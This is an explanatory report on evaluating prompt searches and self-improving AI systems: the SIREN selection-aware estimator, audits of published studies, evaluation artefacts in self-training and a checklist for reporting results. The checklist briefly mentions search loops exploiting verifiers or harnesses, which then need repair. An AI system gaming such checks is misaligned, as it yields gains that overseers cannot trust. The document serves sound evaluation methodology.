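Someone choosing between two optimizers wants to know how good a prompt each of them usually returns, which the score of one winner doesn't answer. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* defines the relevant quantity as the expected score, on new items, of whatever prompt a search returns for a given budget. Its method, SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split Evaluation), approximates this from the shortlist that a finished search leaves behind:

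1. Freeze the shortlist and take a pool of items that the search never used.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with higher scores getting more weight.
3. Take the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with other random splits, ten in the experiments, and average the results.
5. Multiply each item's contribution by a random number, 2,000 times over, to see how much the estimate varies. The contribution includes the item's effect on the weights, so the resulting interval accounts for selection.

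SIREN doesn't rerun the search, and it can give intervals for the difference between two systems or two budgets. Its guarantee assumes a large pool of independent items from the distribution the user cares about, a fixed shortlist, and weights that change smoothly with the scores. Smoothness matters when candidates are nearly tied. Coverage (how often the intervals contained the true value) fell to 89.8% in simulations that always picked the top candidate, but stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with smooth weights.

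The interval is conditional on the finished search. Running the search again could produce a different shortlist, and the interval doesn't include that part of the uncertainty about the full procedure.

The default weights are also nearly equal. A candidate's weight is proportional to exp(score/τ), with τ = 1 and scores between 0 and 1. If two candidates score 0.70 and 0.60, they get 52.5% and 47.5% of the weight, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's plain average. With τ = 0.02, the higher-scoring candidate would get 99.3%.

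The even weights probably explain much of the method's apparent advantage. On maths questions with prompts from random search, the top candidate's score on the pool was on average 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, but that value describes a user who picks almost at random from the shortlist. Measured against their own targets, the top score and SIREN had average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points. A user who will deploy the top prompt should lower τ or score that prompt on separate final items.

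### What audits of published studies found

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 114 studies of AI systems that improve themselves or other systems. The studies include prompt and program searches as well as methods that train models. Of the 90 that call their own system recursively self-improving:

- 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in selection;
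- 51% gave any uncertainty for the main result;
- 37% compared it with an alternative on the same budget;
- 22% repeated the whole search and tested the outcome at least twice.

The first figure is probably too high. A language model did most of the coding, and a third reader sided with the human coder in 174 of the 177 cases where the two disagreed on a random sample. In that sample, only 45% of these studies tested on tasks not used for selection, and 14% had tested repeats.

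Of the 114 studies, 24 reported gains that carried over only partly or not at all. One of them, Athanor, re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates, and 19 had first scores higher than the average of their later ones, as the winner's curse predicts. Most of the other 90 studies didn't report selection and independent scores in a form that would reveal a gap between them.

Hu and Tang also cite Arce (2026), who audited 41 papers on self-improving agents and concluded that most fall into at least two "evaluation traps" and commonly omit controls needed for a valid result.

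In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran several self-training methods, which adjust a model's weights using its own answers, and put an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluation. Any change in the copy's results had to be an artefact.

They found seven ways to reach a false conclusion. With one answer per problem on 200 maths problems, the untrained model seemed to lose nine correct answers and gain six. Much of this change came from the server processing many requests together. In a direct test, 16 verdicts changed with 64 simultaneous requests and 4 with one request at a time. The untrained model also seemed to acquire new abilities when it solved 7 of 25 competition problems that it had failed 128 times before. In another case, a limit on answer length made the most effective training method look the most destructive.

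Scores in prompt searches also vary between runs. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs, the same starting prompt scored between 61.0 and 64.3% on the same 600 GSM8K questions. A search can measure this noise by submitting its starting prompt several times as if it were a new candidate, with stored answers turned off. A single repeat can mislead. Xu and colleagues' stricter definition of a newly solved problem removed every false gain in one comparison, but still gave a false-gain rate of 5.8% over 110 comparisons.

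### What a report should state

- **Both scores, with uncertainty.** Give the starting candidate's and the winner's scores on the selection set and on the final set, with a standard error or interval for each gain.
- **The number of candidates and runs.** Include failed and abandoned runs. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop that tries 99 useless candidates one at a time still accepts 4.2 of them on average and shows a gain of 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, if the errors are independent.
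- **How often each set was used.** Say who or what saw the items, how many candidates they scored, and whether any final score led to a change.
- **A simple baseline with an equal budget.** Random sampling is a good default, with the same task description for both methods. Name the budget, because methods with equal costs can differ in time. At $20 per maths problem, Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods took one to three hours and ShinkaEvolve about ten. A careful hand-written prompt is also worth testing. Hu and Tang wrote 141 words defining the 50 TREC labels, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 17.3 points, close to the 20.4 that the loops gained with 256 selection items. For the smaller model, the definitions added only 0.8 points and the loops 24.2.
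- **Tolerances and scoring rules.** For a construction, give the verifier's tolerance and the score after removing every violation. For text, explain what counts as a right answer.
- **Exploits and repairs.** Describe each exploit, the repair, and whether the search restarted afterwards. Count human help too. In one robotics study that Chen and colleagues examined, people repaired the harness about twice for every change the loop accepted.

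Hu and Tang's GEPA runs on TREC with 16 selection items give these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gain on the selection set | 38.8 points (standard error 4.6) |
| Gain on the final set | 19.2 points (standard error 2.0) |
| Runs | 5; a later set of 5 gained 17.5 points on the final set |
| Candidates | About 40 rewrites per run, within 1,000 metric calls |
| Feedback items | 256, shown to the proposer three at a time |
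| Selection items | 16, reused for every rewrite that passed a first test on feedback items |
| Final items | 600, used after the search to score up to 12 prompts per run; these scores didn't affect GEPA's choice |
| Overlap | 12 final questions have exact copies in the data that supplied the other two sets |
| Simple baseline with an equal budget | None |
| Scoring rule | Right or wrong, with no partial credit; unreadable answers count as wrong |
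| Exploits | None reported |
| Repairs | Failed model calls had counted as wrong answers, and long prompts had exceeded the proposer's input limit; all runs restarted after each repair |

The main gap is the missing baseline. With the same model answering the questions, four runs of Hu and Tang's simple loop ended with prompts that scored 63.5 to 68.5% on TREC, and a long GEPA run produced one that scored 69.5%. Those runs had different budgets and larger selection sets, but they suggest a simpler search might have found a prompt almost as good.
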